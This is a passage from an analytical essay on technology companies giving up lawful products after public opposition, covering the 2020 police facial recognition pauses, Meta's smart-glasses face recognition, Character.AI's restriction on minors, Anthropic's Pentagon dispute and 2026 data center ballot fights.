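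| Given up | "General purpose" facial recognition and analysis software, for every customer | Police use of Rekognition, which its terms soon defined as comparing faces in criminal investigations | Sales to police departments in the United States |
| Still allowed | Products that are not "general purpose" | Searches for missing people and trafficking victims, and functions that don't compare faces | Other customers, including police abroad |
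| Condition for ending it | None | One year, then indefinite from May 2021 | A national law "grounded in human rights" |
| Police business before | Not a major supplier | Some police customers, number unpublished | No sales to US police |

In a letter to members of Congress, IBM (2020) wrote that it no longer offered facial recognition software and opposed anyone's use of the technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling. Axios's *IBM is exiting the face recognition business* (2020) described this as leaving the general-purpose market. Peters's *IBM will no longer develop facial recognition technology* (2020) reported that IBM would also stop developing and researching the technology, but the letter's sentence about products does not commit the company to that.

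Amazon's pause was shorter and narrower, Vanian (2020) reported the same evening in *Amazon bars police from using its facial recognition technology for a year*. Amazon hoped a year would give Congress time to write rules, and it exempted groups such as Thorn, which uses Rekognition to help find trafficked children. On May 18, 2021, about three weeks before the year was up, Amazon extended the pause indefinitely, according to the ACLU (2021). Amazon gave no reason for the extension.

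Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, set the only condition that depended on someone else's action. Vanian (2020), in *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police*, quotes him refusing to sell the technology to American police departments until the country had a national law. He acknowledged that Microsoft wasn't selling it to any. In the same interview, Smith warned against responsible companies ceding the market to firms unwilling to take a stand. This familiar substitution argument seems at odds with his announcement.

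None of the three was a major supplier of facial recognition to the police. The leading companies, NEC, Idemia and Clearview AI, did not pause, according to The Nation Thailand's *Black Lives Matter could change facial recognition forever* (2020), a reprint of the Washington Post column. Clearview, which sells searches of billions of photos collected from websites and social media, told the columnist that its product was used only after a crime, to identify suspects.

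Advocacy groups called Amazon's pause a "public relations stunt" (Thorbecke, 2020, *Advocacy groups call Amazon's 1-year ban on police use of facial recognition*). The charge has some force, since a company that gives up a small line of business during a national protest gets a lot of credit and loses little revenue. It is less fair to IBM, which dropped the product for all its customers. The Washington Examiner's *Tech giants back off from providing facial recognition to police* quotes the opposite complaint from the head of an identity verification company, who thought clear terms of use would do more good than suspension.

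Critics worried more specifically about Microsoft's lobbying. According to The Nation Thailand, the company had backed a Washington state law, sponsored by a state senator who was a Microsoft employee, that set conditions on government use without forbidding it. In California it had supported a bill that about 65 civil rights organizations opposed, and which failed the week before the pause. If a company promises to wait for a law while lobbying for a permissive one, its pause can help bring about the conditions for selling. Microsoft had asked for regulation since 2018, well before it had any protest to placate, so it probably did want rules, and the dispute was over how strict they should be.

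### How the pledges held up

Amazon's pledge has caused the most argument. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* compared archived copies of Amazon's terms of service. The wording that limits the pause to "criminal investigations" first appears in a copy from June 26, 2020, sixteen days after the announcement, which had referred only to police use. A copy from June 24 does not mention the pause. Amazon may just have been writing its pledge into a contract for the first time, but anyone who read only the announcement would have expected a broader rule.

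In January 2024 the news site FedScoop noticed that the US Justice Department's inventory of AI projects listed an FBI project called Tyr, which would customize Rekognition to find "nudity, weapons, explosives, and other identifying information" in lawfully acquired images and videos. Amazon replied that the pause covered only police departments' use of face comparison in criminal investigations, and that nothing in the entry showed a violation. Amazon was right that the entry didn't show a violation, because Rekognition has a separate function for detecting objects such as guns. But Computer Weekly had also asked whether the pause applied to federal agencies and whether Amazon had blocked the FBI from the face functions. Amazon's reply did not settle either question, and the FBI declined to comment.

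Charles Forrest, a former Amazon employee, made a more serious allegation in Britain, claiming that the company had broken its promise by supplying Rekognition's facial recognition to British police, including for their national database of mugshots. Biometric Update, which covered the dispute in *AWS says it's keeping its word on cops' use of Rekognition*, had not verified his documents. Amazon denied the claim, though it had first responded by stressing that a voluntary pause is not a legal obligation. Outsiders cannot check a promise like this, and the company can redefine or end it without asking anyone.

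The wording of IBM's 2020 commitment also mattered. In 2023 the company won a £54.7 million contract to build a biometrics platform for the British Home Office that would include face matching for the police. IBM maintained that this was consistent with its commitment because the system was not general-purpose and not for mass surveillance. The civil liberties groups that had praised IBM's exit had not understood it to allow police work of this kind.

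Microsoft has extended its rule to its newer Azure OpenAI service, which gives customers access to OpenAI's models. American police may not use the service for facial recognition.

Amazon's pause covered police customers, so it did not apply to the company's own cameras. Ring, Amazon's doorbell subsidiary, did not offer facial recognition in 2020. In December 2025, Ring launched Familiar Faces, which lets homeowners label the people who come to their door. Amazon left the feature switched off in Illinois, Texas and Portland, Oregon, where laws restrict the collection of faceprints.

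### Police kept using it

The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, Amazon's best-known police customer, suspended its use of Rekognition when the pause began. It had used the software to search about 300,000 jail photos, for roughly $7 a month according to a 2019 Washington Post report. Amazon already sold computing to organizations of every size, and at that price thousands of small departments could have afforded face searches. The pause may therefore have prevented wider police use, though nobody knows how many departments would have bought the service.

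Police departments could still get facial recognition from other companies. Clearview's chief executive told the BBC in March 2023 that the company had run nearly a million searches for American police. Since 2025, US immigration agents have used a phone app, Mobile Fortify, to identify people they photograph in the street. The Department of Homeland Security's inventory lists NEC as the app's supplier.

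The harm that protesters feared also came from companies that never paused. In January 2020, police wrongly arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in front of his family near Detroit for stealing watches, after a facial recognition search of a blurred still from a shop's camera returned his old driver's license photo. He spent about 30 hours in custody. The search system used algorithms from NEC and a smaller firm, Rank One. The New York Times first reported the arrest two weeks after the three announcements. In 2022, police in Georgia jailed Randal Reid for nearly a week over thefts in Louisiana, a state he had never visited, after a Louisiana detective relied on a match from Clearview. By January 2025, the Washington Post had found at least eight Americans wrongfully arrested after a facial recognition match, most of them Black.

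That is a small number beside a million searches, but it is a minimum, because police often don't disclose that they used the software, and someone who pleads guilty to a minor charge may never learn about it. In these cases detectives also treated a possible match as an identification, without checking, for instance, where the suspect was on the day of the crime. In 2024 Detroit settled with Williams and agreed that its officers would no longer arrest anyone on a facial recognition result alone. That addresses the cause of his arrest more directly than a pause by a company that hadn't supplied the software.

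Legislators did more than the companies, though unevenly. By May 2021, Crockford and Takei counted nearly 20 cities with bans on government use. The ACLU's list from that month includes Boston, Minneapolis, New Orleans and both Portlands, as well as state restrictions in Vermont and Virginia. New Orleans and Virginia loosened theirs in 2022, after worry about crime had grown. Even so, about 15 states had some legal limit on police use by the start of 2025. The most powerful law was a 2008 Illinois statute that requires companies to get consent before collecting someone's faceprint. The ACLU used it to sue Clearview, which agreed in 2022 to stop selling its database to most private companies nationwide and, for five years, to any police in Illinois.

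As of December 2026, the United States has no national law governing police use of facial recognition. In June 2020 Democrats proposed a police reform bill that would have limited federal agents' use of the technology and banned it on body cameras, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon implements a one-year moratorium on police use*. The House passed versions of the bill in 2020 and 2021, but the Senate passed neither. Members of Congress have introduced bills for a federal moratorium several times since.

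### Whose opposition the companies answered

The marchers of June 2020 did not represent majority opinion on facial recognition. In a November 2021 survey, published in March 2022, the Pew Research Center found that 46 percent of American adults thought widespread police use of the technology would be a good idea for society, 27 percent thought it a bad idea and 27 percent were unsure. That survey came after the pauses, but a Pew survey from June 2019 also found a favorable view, with 56 percent trusting the police to use the technology responsibly.

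In the 2022 survey, 78 percent of respondents expected that police would probably or definitely find more missing people with facial recognition. But 69 percent expected police to use it to track everyone's location, and 66 percent expected them to watch Black and Hispanic neighborhoods much more than others. Many people evidently thought the police would abuse facial recognition and still wanted them to have it, perhaps because they did not expect the abuse to affect them.

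Opinion was less favorable among those most exposed. In 2019, 43 percent of Black adults trusted the police to use facial recognition responsibly, compared with 61 percent of white adults. The companies' pauses were therefore closer to the views of an affected minority than to those of the general public, although Black adults were themselves divided.

Pew's figures count against the pauses if the opposition was supposed to speak for the country, because a company guided by those figures on what Americans wanted would have kept selling. But opponents also had a strong complaint about an unfair burden. Under Hansson's rule for imposing risk, a system of risk-taking is judged on whether it is equitable as well as whether it benefits people overall. Black Americans faced more wrong matches and more policing, and they could not opt out. Researchers at Georgetown University estimated in 2016 that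 half of American adults were already in a facial recognition database that police could search.

The people affected include those who would gain from facial recognition, such as victims of crime and the families of missing children. Amazon's exemptions kept the service available for some of them, but not for victims of unsolved robberies, who also took no part in the meetings with campaigners. A temporary pause that leaves the question to a legislature is easier to defend to those victims than a permanent refusal, because their representatives can settle it. Amazon and Microsoft both described their decisions as pauses of this kind.

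### What the pauses achieved

By that standard, the pauses failed. Amazon wanted to give Congress time to legislate, but Congress passed no federal law on police use of facial recognition that year or in the five years after it. Amazon later dropped the deadline and stopped saying what would end the pause. Microsoft still refuses to sell the technology to police because Congress has not passed the law it asked for, but it had no police sales to lose, and its absence from the market put no pressure on legislators. Police who wanted to delay a federal law could buy from other suppliers. IBM asked for a national dialogue on whether police should use the technology at all. Americans did argue about it, but campaigners had been trying to start that argument since 2018, and George Floyd's murder did more to spread it than IBM's letter.

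The companies did not promise to stop police from using facial recognition, so it would be unfair to judge them as if they had. Their withdrawal still had some value that their statements did not mention. It kept cheap products from the largest cloud companies out of American policing for more than six years, and it gave city councils a precedent, since legislators could point out that even Amazon thought police shouldn't have the software yet. Several cities on the ACLU's list passed bans in the months after the announcements, but San Francisco and others had acted earlier and Boston was already holding hearings, so the pauses probably helped a movement that was already winning.

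The pledges have also outlasted many corporate promises from that summer. Neither Amazon nor Microsoft has announced that it will resume selling facial recognition to American police, even after public anger faded. The market may never have been worth the trouble to them. They have lost little by keeping the pledges, so the pledges are weak evidence of what a developer would do if opponents asked it to give up a product it depends on.

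### Meta's withdrawal and return

Meta shows how differently a company may behave when the product matters to it. In November 2021 it shut down the Facebook system that suggested names for people in users' photos, and said it would delete more than a billion faceprints. This was only partly a case of forgoing something lawful, because users in Illinois had sued under the state's faceprint law and Meta paid $650 million to settle. In 2024 it agreed to pay Texas another $1.4 billion. The company had not given up on the technology, either. BuzzFeed News had reported in February 2021 that it was considering facial recognition for smart glasses.

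Facebook's system mostly recognized people who had accounts, but facial recognition in smart glasses, such as Meta's Ray-Bans, could affect anyone the wearer meets. In February 2026 the New York Times reported that Meta planned to add the feature, known internally as NameTag. The newspaper quoted an internal document that proposed launching it during a "dynamic political environment", when critics would be busy with other things. A company has reason to time a launch this way if it sees opponents only as a risk to that launch.

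The feature drew immediate opposition. The privacy group EPIC (2026) asked federal and state regulators to keep it off the market. In a letter published in March, Senator Markey and two other Democratic senators demanded details, while granting that the technology might benefit blind people (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). Meta answered in April that it would take a very thoughtful approach before any launch.

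On June 4, WIRED's *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses* reported that Meta had been building a face-recognition feature called NameTag into the app that runs the glasses since January. The app had more than 50 million downloads, and the code was already on millions of phones. The feature was switched off, but the code could turn faces captured by the glasses into faceprints, compare them with faceprints stored on the phone, and alert the wearer to a match. It could also crop and save the faces it failed to recognize. Two outside researchers examined the app for WIRED and reproduced key parts of the analysis.

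Meta removed the code the next day. According to Engadget's *Meta quietly removes face-recognition code from its smart glasses app*, Meta spokesman Andy Stone had dismissed WIRED's questions by saying "the feature does not exist", and later described it as a pilot on which Meta had made no final decision. Quintin and Alajaji (2026), who work for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, credited the public outcry in *VICTORY*. Quintin was one of the researchers who had checked the code. *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Meta denied the timing was related. The denial is hard to believe, but the removal was a small concession, since Meta could put the code back in any update.

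In July Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, confirmed that the company was still exploring facial recognition for its AI glasses. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses*, quotes him as saying that blind users most often ask to know who is in the room with them, and that veterans with brain injuries ask for help remembering whom they are talking to. The same month, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Meta added a privacy-safety feature to its AI glasses*, reported that Meta was also testing a "super-sensing" prototype.

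In September two parents and their children filed a proposed class action alleging that Meta illegally used children's Facebook and Instagram photos for the facial recognition software. AV Club's *More parents sue Meta over how it treats their children* reports that the plaintiffs want up to $5,000 for each violation and that Meta calls the suit meritless. On October 29 Senators Ron Wyden and Edward Markey accused Meta of launching the glasses in 2021 despite knowing the risks to bystanders, according to Slashdot's *Two US Senators Raise Privacy Concerns About Meta's 'Pervert Glasses'* (2026). They gave the company until November 25 to answer (Mangalam, 2026, *Senators send stern letter to Meta over privacy risks*).

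Bosworth's examples deserve a serious answer, because not knowing who has walked into the room is a daily hardship for a blind person. But he described a tool for recognizing people the wearer already knows, and Meta could build one that stores only the faces of friends who have agreed. The code WIRED found kept strangers' faces, and the database on the phone was set up to receive updates from Meta. WIRED's *Meta Tapped a Pentagon Supplier to Prototype Face Recognition for Its Glasses* reports that Meta had licensed software for a prototype from Rank One, whose algorithm was part of the search that led to Robert Williams's arrest, and that the license allowed up to 10 million faces. The limit doesn't prove what Meta intended, and the prototype never reached users. But 10 million is far more people than any wearer knows, and Meta declined to answer when WIRED asked whether the tool was for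 blind people and whether strangers' faces would ever be sent back to its servers.

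## AI products, military uses and data centers contested since 2025

Meta denied that the outcry over its smart glasses played any part in its decision to remove the face-recognition code. Companies seldom credit their critics, and lawsuits, regulators and costs often push them toward the same decisions as public anger does. A company that drops a product because a jury might award damages might drop it even if the public didn't care. The cases since 2025 are easier to compare if these pressures are considered separately.

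### Character.AI and minors

Character.AI runs an app on which people create chatbot characters and talk to them. The characters range from video-game heroes to imitations of celebrities, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025). On October 29, 2025, the company announced that by November 25 it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with the characters. In the meantime it limited teenagers to two hours of chat a day and lowered the limit over the following weeks. The company also planned to check ages with its own software and outside tools, and to offer teenagers new ways of making videos and stories instead, according to Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, lists the restriction as in force from November 25.

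Teenagers could still lawfully use Character.AI's chatbots when the company announced its ban, but Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots*, attributes the change to mounting lawsuits and regulatory pressure. The best-known suit came from Megan Garcia, a Florida mother whose 14-year-old son killed himself in 2024 after months of conversation with one of the company's characters. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, demanded information from Character.AI and other chatbot companies about risks to children. California passed a law on companion chatbots in October, and the day before Character.AI's announcement, two senators introduced a bill to ban such chatbots for minors nationwide. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology, agreed to settle Garcia's case and several others.

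The company said it had acted on feedback from regulators, safety experts and parents, making this one of the few cases in which a developer named its objectors as a reason. But some of those parents were suing the company, so it faced their moral complaint and the legal threat together. National opinion played no visible part. The commercial cost was modest, since the company said minors made up less than a tenth of its users, and the new video and story features gave it a way to keep them.

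A 14-year-old's choice to use a companion chatbot counts for much less than an adult's. The parents who objected on a child's behalf were therefore close to the affected public, and they were complaining about a grave harm.

The effect of the restriction is less certain. Child safety advocates praised it, but Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) describes doubts about whether the age checks would work. Teenagers who are turned away can also ask a general-purpose chatbot to play the same character. Some teenagers relied on these conversations for company, though the gradual reduction in hours at least gave them time to adjust.

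### Ring and Flock Safety

Amazon's Ring announced a partnership in October 2025 with Flock Safety, which runs one of the largest networks of license-plate cameras in the United States. A Ring feature called Community Requests lets police ask camera owners for footage, which owners may share or decline to share by ignoring the request. The partnership would have let police who used Flock's systems make requests through this feature.

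Four months later, during the Super Bowl, Ring advertised a different feature, Search Party, which uses AI and cameras across a neighborhood to find a lost dog. Many viewers thought it would work just as well for finding a person. The two companies canceled their partnership within days, on February 12, 2026.

The Associated Press, in Fortune's *Amazon’s Ring decides maybe partnering with a police surveillance firm* (2026), noted that Search Party had nothing to do with Flock and that Ring did not mention the advertisement. Ring (2026) said the integration would have needed "significantly more time and resources than anticipated". Flock Safety's *An Update on Ring Partnership* (2026) attributed the decision to months of talks with customers, public officials and community groups about accountability and lawful use. Senator Markey's office (2026) linked the decision to the backlash against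 the advertisement and to his own years of oversight.

Ring's explanation could be true but incomplete, because the timing seems unlikely to have been a coincidence. Engineering work that seemed worthwhile in October might not have seemed so in February, once the project had also become a political liability. Critics already feared that immigration agents were using Flock's cameras. Flock denied having contracts with Immigration and Customs Enforcement, but acknowledged that its customers own the data and that it cannot stop a police department from sharing it with a federal agency.

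Ring gave up an integration that had never launched or carried any customer's video, which was not what had angered the objectors. It kept Search Party and Community Requests, and it had a case for keeping the latter. After a shooting near Brown University in December 2025, seven neighbors answered a police request with 168 videos, one of which led to a new key witness. Camera owners choose whether to share video in such cases, but the people walking past have not agreed to anything. The Electronic Frontier Foundation warned that Ring could combine Search Party with the face recognition it already sells, which would expose those people.

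### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, the AI developer Anthropic refused to allow a lawful use of its technology that its own government wanted. It was negotiating a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", including in its most sensitive military and intelligence work. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

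The argument was over lawful uses, because neither mass surveillance nor autonomous weapons are illegal outright. American agencies can buy location records and browsing histories from data brokers without a warrant, and an AI system could combine these records into a profile of nearly everyone. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but that is weaker than a ban on autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own policy. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that existing AI was too unreliable to choose targets on its own and that mass surveillance was incompatible with democratic values, rather than basing his case on what the public wanted.

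On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. Built In calls this an unprecedented move against an American company. The designation threatened more than Anthropic's contract, because it also required defense contractors to keep Claude out of their work for the Pentagon.

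That same night OpenAI announced an agreement to supply its models for the Pentagon's classified networks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement respected limits similar to Anthropic's on domestic mass surveillance and on the use of force without human responsibility. Critics found that the published terms relied heavily on existing law, which Anthropic had considered inadequate. Some users called for a boycott of ChatGPT, and over the weekend Claude rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps. Several hundred employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting Anthropic's limits. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware work, resigned.

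Within days Altman conceded that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added wording against the intentional surveillance of Americans. This is a fairly clear example of opposition narrowing a lawful deployment, though the word "intentional" would still allow agents to collect Americans' data while looking for something else. Outsiders cannot see what happens on a classified network, so this promise is even harder to check than Amazon's promise about police use of Rekognition.

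The app rankings are weak evidence of what the country thought. A few hundred thousand enthusiasts can move an app to the top of a chart by downloading it, and people who approved of the Pentagon's position had no equivalent way to show it. Employees have more influence than customers here because they are scarce and expensive to replace, but they are even less representative of the general public.

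### What the courts have decided

Anthropic sued, and on March 26 Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the government's measures. She wrote that punishing the company for bringing public scrutiny to the government's contracting position was "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*. On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic in another written order. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported that she found the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism, and that the government was likely to fight the ruling.

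Anthropic is still contesting a separate Pentagon designation, made under another statute, in the federal appeals court in Washington. In April that court refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. In the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*, Undersecretary Emil Michael insists that the company is still designated.

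Lin's rulings protect a company from retaliation when it criticizes the government in a contract dispute. They do not decide whether Anthropic was right to want its two limits. DW reports that in March she acknowledged that the government was free to stop using Anthropic's products.

### Private judgment and elected authority

The Pentagon's main objection, reported by S&P Global, was that it could not allow a private company to dictate how the military uses its tools in a national security emergency. Voters elect the president and Congress, Congress writes the laws of war and surveillance, and officers answer to both, but nobody elected Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei. If every supplier added its own conditions, the military would fight under rules that company boards had written and could change.

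Anyone who accepts the earlier argument that a developer has no standing to decide for everyone should take this point seriously. Critics of the technology industry usually complain that it governs without a mandate, so they cannot consistently praise it for overruling a government just because they like the result.

The reply is that no supplier has to sell for every purpose. A company that declines a contract does not govern anyone, because the government can still buy elsewhere, build its own system or do without. In 2016 Pfizer restricted sales of its drugs so that American prisons could not use them in executions, which were lawful and had majority support in several of the states concerned. This made executions harder to carry out, but the states still decided whether to execute people, and they looked for other drugs and methods.

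OpenAI's agreement gave the government another supplier within hours. If Anthropic hoped to keep AI out of these uses, that removed much of the effect of its refusal. But the refusal turned an obscure contract clause into a national argument, and OpenAI ended up with stricter wording than it had first accepted.

But the reply is weaker for a sole supplier, whose refusal comes close to a veto, at least until a rival is ready. Early in 2026 Claude was the only one of the most advanced models already in use on the Pentagon's classified systems. The reply is also weaker for a company that sells its product and keeps a say over each use than for one that refuses to sell. A general who has built a plan around a tool has reason to fear that its maker will object halfway through. Anthropic would answer that its two limits were in the terms from the start, so nobody who signed them would be surprised.

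"Elected authority" also includes Congress, which had passed no law on this kind of AI surveillance, so "all lawful purposes" would in practice have meant whatever the Defense Department's own lawyers considered lawful. If Congress had debated and authorized the use, Anthropic could still refuse to take part, much as a doctor may refuse to take part in a lawful execution, but it could not say that the public had yet to decide. If the country needs a particular supplier, Congress can pass a law compelling it to cooperate, which legislators would have to defend in public, whereas blacklisting the company avoids that debate.

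On balance, the reply succeeds in defending a company's refusal to supply, as long as the company doesn't interfere with other suppliers and obeys any law that Congress passes. It doesn't show that the refusal was wise or that the public supported it. A company claiming public support would need evidence for it, which Anthropic did not offer.

### Data centers and the comparison with mining

A data center is a building full of computers, and the largest ones train and run AI models. Building one is different from deploying an AI system, but developers need computers to deploy anything. Data centers are the part of the AI industry most like mines, because they occupy a particular place, their neighbors live with the noise and the demand for water, and most of the profits go elsewhere.

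In *Why AI and data centre growth risks stalling without a social licence*, Oleszczuk and Greene-Dewasmes at the World Economic Forum call a social license a precondition for building data centers. They quote Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella saying that the industry must "earn the social permission to consume energy".

Unlike a mine, a data center can be built in many places, because many have the power, land and network connection it needs. A village that refuses a mine can keep the ore in the ground, but a town that refuses a data center may send the project to another town, which may be poorer or less organized. The burdens also extend beyond local noise. When a utility builds power lines and plants for a large new customer, households across the region may pay for them, including people who had no vote in the town that approved the project.

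### Counting the projects opponents stopped

Several organizations keep count, and their figures differ because they count different things.

| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | January to March 2026 | Projects that local opposition blocked or delayed | At least 75, worth about $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April to June 2026 | The same | 45, worth $68 billion |
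| Heatmap Pro | 2026, up to early October | Projects canceled after sustained local opposition | At least $260 billion, about half of it from July to September |
| Relae | July to September 2026 | Projects stopped because of community opposition | 16, up from 7 a year earlier |

The first row comes from Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) and the second from TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, includes delayed projects in its totals, and these may still open. Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) explains that Heatmap Pro, the climate news site's research service, follows public officials, regulatory filings and local newspapers, and counts only cancellations. Johnson's *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (2026) describes the narrowest count, which is by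 Relae, a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct.

*Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) puts halted investment in the third quarter at an estimated $64 billion, about half of Heatmap's figure. Counting projects halted after opposition is a looser test than counting those halted because of it. Projects also fail because financing falls through or the utility cannot supply enough power, and if residents were protesting at the time, whoever tracks cancellations has to judge what stopped the project.

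Heatmap considers its figure an undercount, since only about 60 percent of projects disclose how much they plan to invest. If the canceled projects that disclosed nothing were as large as the others, the total would be about $430 billion. But the figure could also be too high, because announced investments are what developers hope to spend, and developers often propose more sites than they expect to build on. The organizations also sell their data to people worried about opposition, which gives them some reason to find more of it.

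The counts do not show a steady rise through 2026. Data Center Watch's total fell by nearly half between the first quarter and the second, but Heatmap found cancellations increasing in the third, and Relae counted more than twice as many in that quarter as a year earlier. Still, every dollar estimate for a single quarter is above $60 billion. Heatmap compares its $260 billion figure with the more than $800 billion that the largest technology companies expected to spend on data centers and AI in 2026. This comparison does not show that opponents stopped a third of the spending, because companies would have spent the money for canceled projects over several years and will spend some of it at other sites.

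Data Center Watch identified 843 groups opposing data centers, spread across every state except Hawaii. One petition against a project in Tennessee gathered more than 500,000 signatures in a quarter, presumably many from people who will never live near it.

### Withdrawn proposals and company offers

Some developers withdrew data center plans before anyone forced them to. In September 2025 Google dropped its request to rezone farmland in Indianapolis minutes before the city council was due to vote. The next month Microsoft gave up a 244-acre site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, citing residents' feedback, and said it would look for another site nearby. Both projects still needed rezoning, so the companies, like Monsanto with its wheat, gave up plans they did not yet have the right to carry out.

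A refusal sometimes changes a project without stopping it. In August 2025 the city council in Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the site of a large data center project known as Project Blue, which meant the developer could not use the city's water. The developer went ahead outside the city limits with a cooling design that needs far less water. Residents who had objected mainly to the project's water use got much of what they wanted, but those who had objected to its electricity demand did not.

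In January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay electricity rates high enough to cover the cost of serving its data centers, to replenish more water than it uses, and not to ask for local property tax breaks. In March several large technology companies signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, promising to pay for the new power their data centers need. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’* that after the November elections OpenAI was promising perks and community benefits.

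J.B. Branch of the advocacy group Public Citizen sees most such gestures as advertising. *Brace yourself for the AI public relations blitz* (Branch, 2026) gives the example of an academy that Meta is starting to train tradespeople to build its data centers. Branch grants that some workers may benefit. His criticism fits the training schemes better than the promises on electricity, because a company that pays the full cost of its power addresses families' specific fear of higher bills, provided that a regulator can enforce the promise.

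### Jobs, taxes and the case for building

The local argument for a data center is similar to the one for a mine. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists jobs, investment, new infrastructure and property tax. Tax is the strongest part of the argument because a data center is full of expensive equipment, sends no children to the schools and needs little from the police.

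Jobs are a weaker argument for data centers. Virginia has more data centers than any other state, and in 2024 its legislature's audit commission found that a typical one employs about 1,500 people at the height of construction but only about 50 once it is running. The tax argument also depends on the town or state collecting the tax. Texas exempts data centers from sales tax, and *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) cites a projected cost of about $3.3 billion from the research group Good Jobs First.

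Supporters can also point out that half of American adults use chatbots, which need data centers to run. If each town refuses and expects the next one to accept, everyone may lose a service that most of them want. This is a good argument against treating every local refusal as a rejection of AI, but it doesn't show that a particular town must accept a data center. A town may reasonably ask for payment, as landowners do, and a developer should be able to pay if its product is as valuable as it claims.

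### The ballots of November 3, 2026

Before voting on data centers directly, some residents voted out officials who had supported them. OPB's *Data centers are expensive, unpopular* (2026) describes how four council members in Festus, Missouri, lost their seats after supporting a $6 billion project. On November 3, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures and sided with limiting or opposing data centers in 40 of them, according to Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), which uses its own criteria, counted 45 measures and found the same result in all but one.

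According to Greenwood (2026), in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*, 27 of the measures directly limited data centers or recorded opposition to new ones. These included five full bans, twelve partial bans, three six-month moratoriums in Maine and two statements of opposition in Illinois. Other measures changed zoning or required a public vote on projects above a certain size. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, therefore overstates the results by writing that voters in the other towns either banned construction or halted every planned facility.

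Ohio alone had 21 ballot measures on data centers, and several passed with more than 70 percent of the vote. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* that residents of Piqua, a city of 20,000 where Meta plans a $1 billion data center, also recalled the mayor and two commissioners who had supported the project. The site could draw up to 1.4 gigawatts, roughly the average demand of a million American homes.

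The 40 results don't show that nearly every American town would vote the same way, because more than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives in places where opponents were already organized. But in an NBC News exit poll, 76 percent of voters said they would oppose a new data center in their own community, so most voters shared the organized opponents' view. The industry had ample opportunity to make its case, and groups tied to Leading the Future, a political fund backed by prominent AI investors, spent millions on races around the country.

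The one exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 940 people where Applied Digital was already building a data center for the software company Oracle. The mayor had signed a nondisclosure agreement with the developer in July 2025, and residents learned of the project about three weeks before construction began that September, according to Michael Swartz, who led the campaign for the measure. Applied Digital responded that it holds town halls and one-on-one meetings well beyond what the law requires.

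Harwood voters rejected the measure by 325 to 105. It would have required independent reviews and a public hearing for large industrial developments of any kind, but it would not have affected the project under construction. The mayor argued that the town was too small to afford the requirements. In Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026), supporters of the measure blamed the campaign against it. The result is poor evidence that Harwood welcomed data centers, though if residents had felt strongly betrayed, they would probably have voted for the hearings.

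A binding vote can also leave a developer with no lawful project to forgo, as happened when Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its charter. Waymo was in the same position in New York. Statewide action has the same effect on a larger scale. The governor of Texas told regulators to halt data center permits in September, and the candidate who defeated him in November wants a moratorium until the state passes new laws. Developers who waited for a formal refusal now face rules that are harder to negotiate than the original complaints about water and bills.

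The contested cases differ most in how much the company had to lose and in what it was willing to say about its critics.

| Case | Legal position | Who objected | What changed | Did the company cite the opposition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, chat for minors | Lawful, with lawsuits and bills pending | Parents, safety experts, regulators | Open-ended chat ended for under-18s | Yes |
| Ring and Flock integration | Lawful | Viewers of an advertisement for another feature, privacy groups, a senator | Canceled before launch | Ring no; Flock cited talks with customers, officials and communities |
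| Anthropic and the Pentagon | Both excluded uses at least partly lawful | Anthropic itself, with support from some users and technology workers | Government blacklisted the company; a judge ruled this illegal, and a second case continues | No; it cited unreliable technology and democratic values |
| OpenAI and the Pentagon | Lawful | Users, employees | Agreement kept, with added wording on surveillance | Partly; Altman admitted that the deal looked bad |
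| Microsoft in Caledonia | Needed rezoning | Residents | Site abandoned, search for another | Yes |
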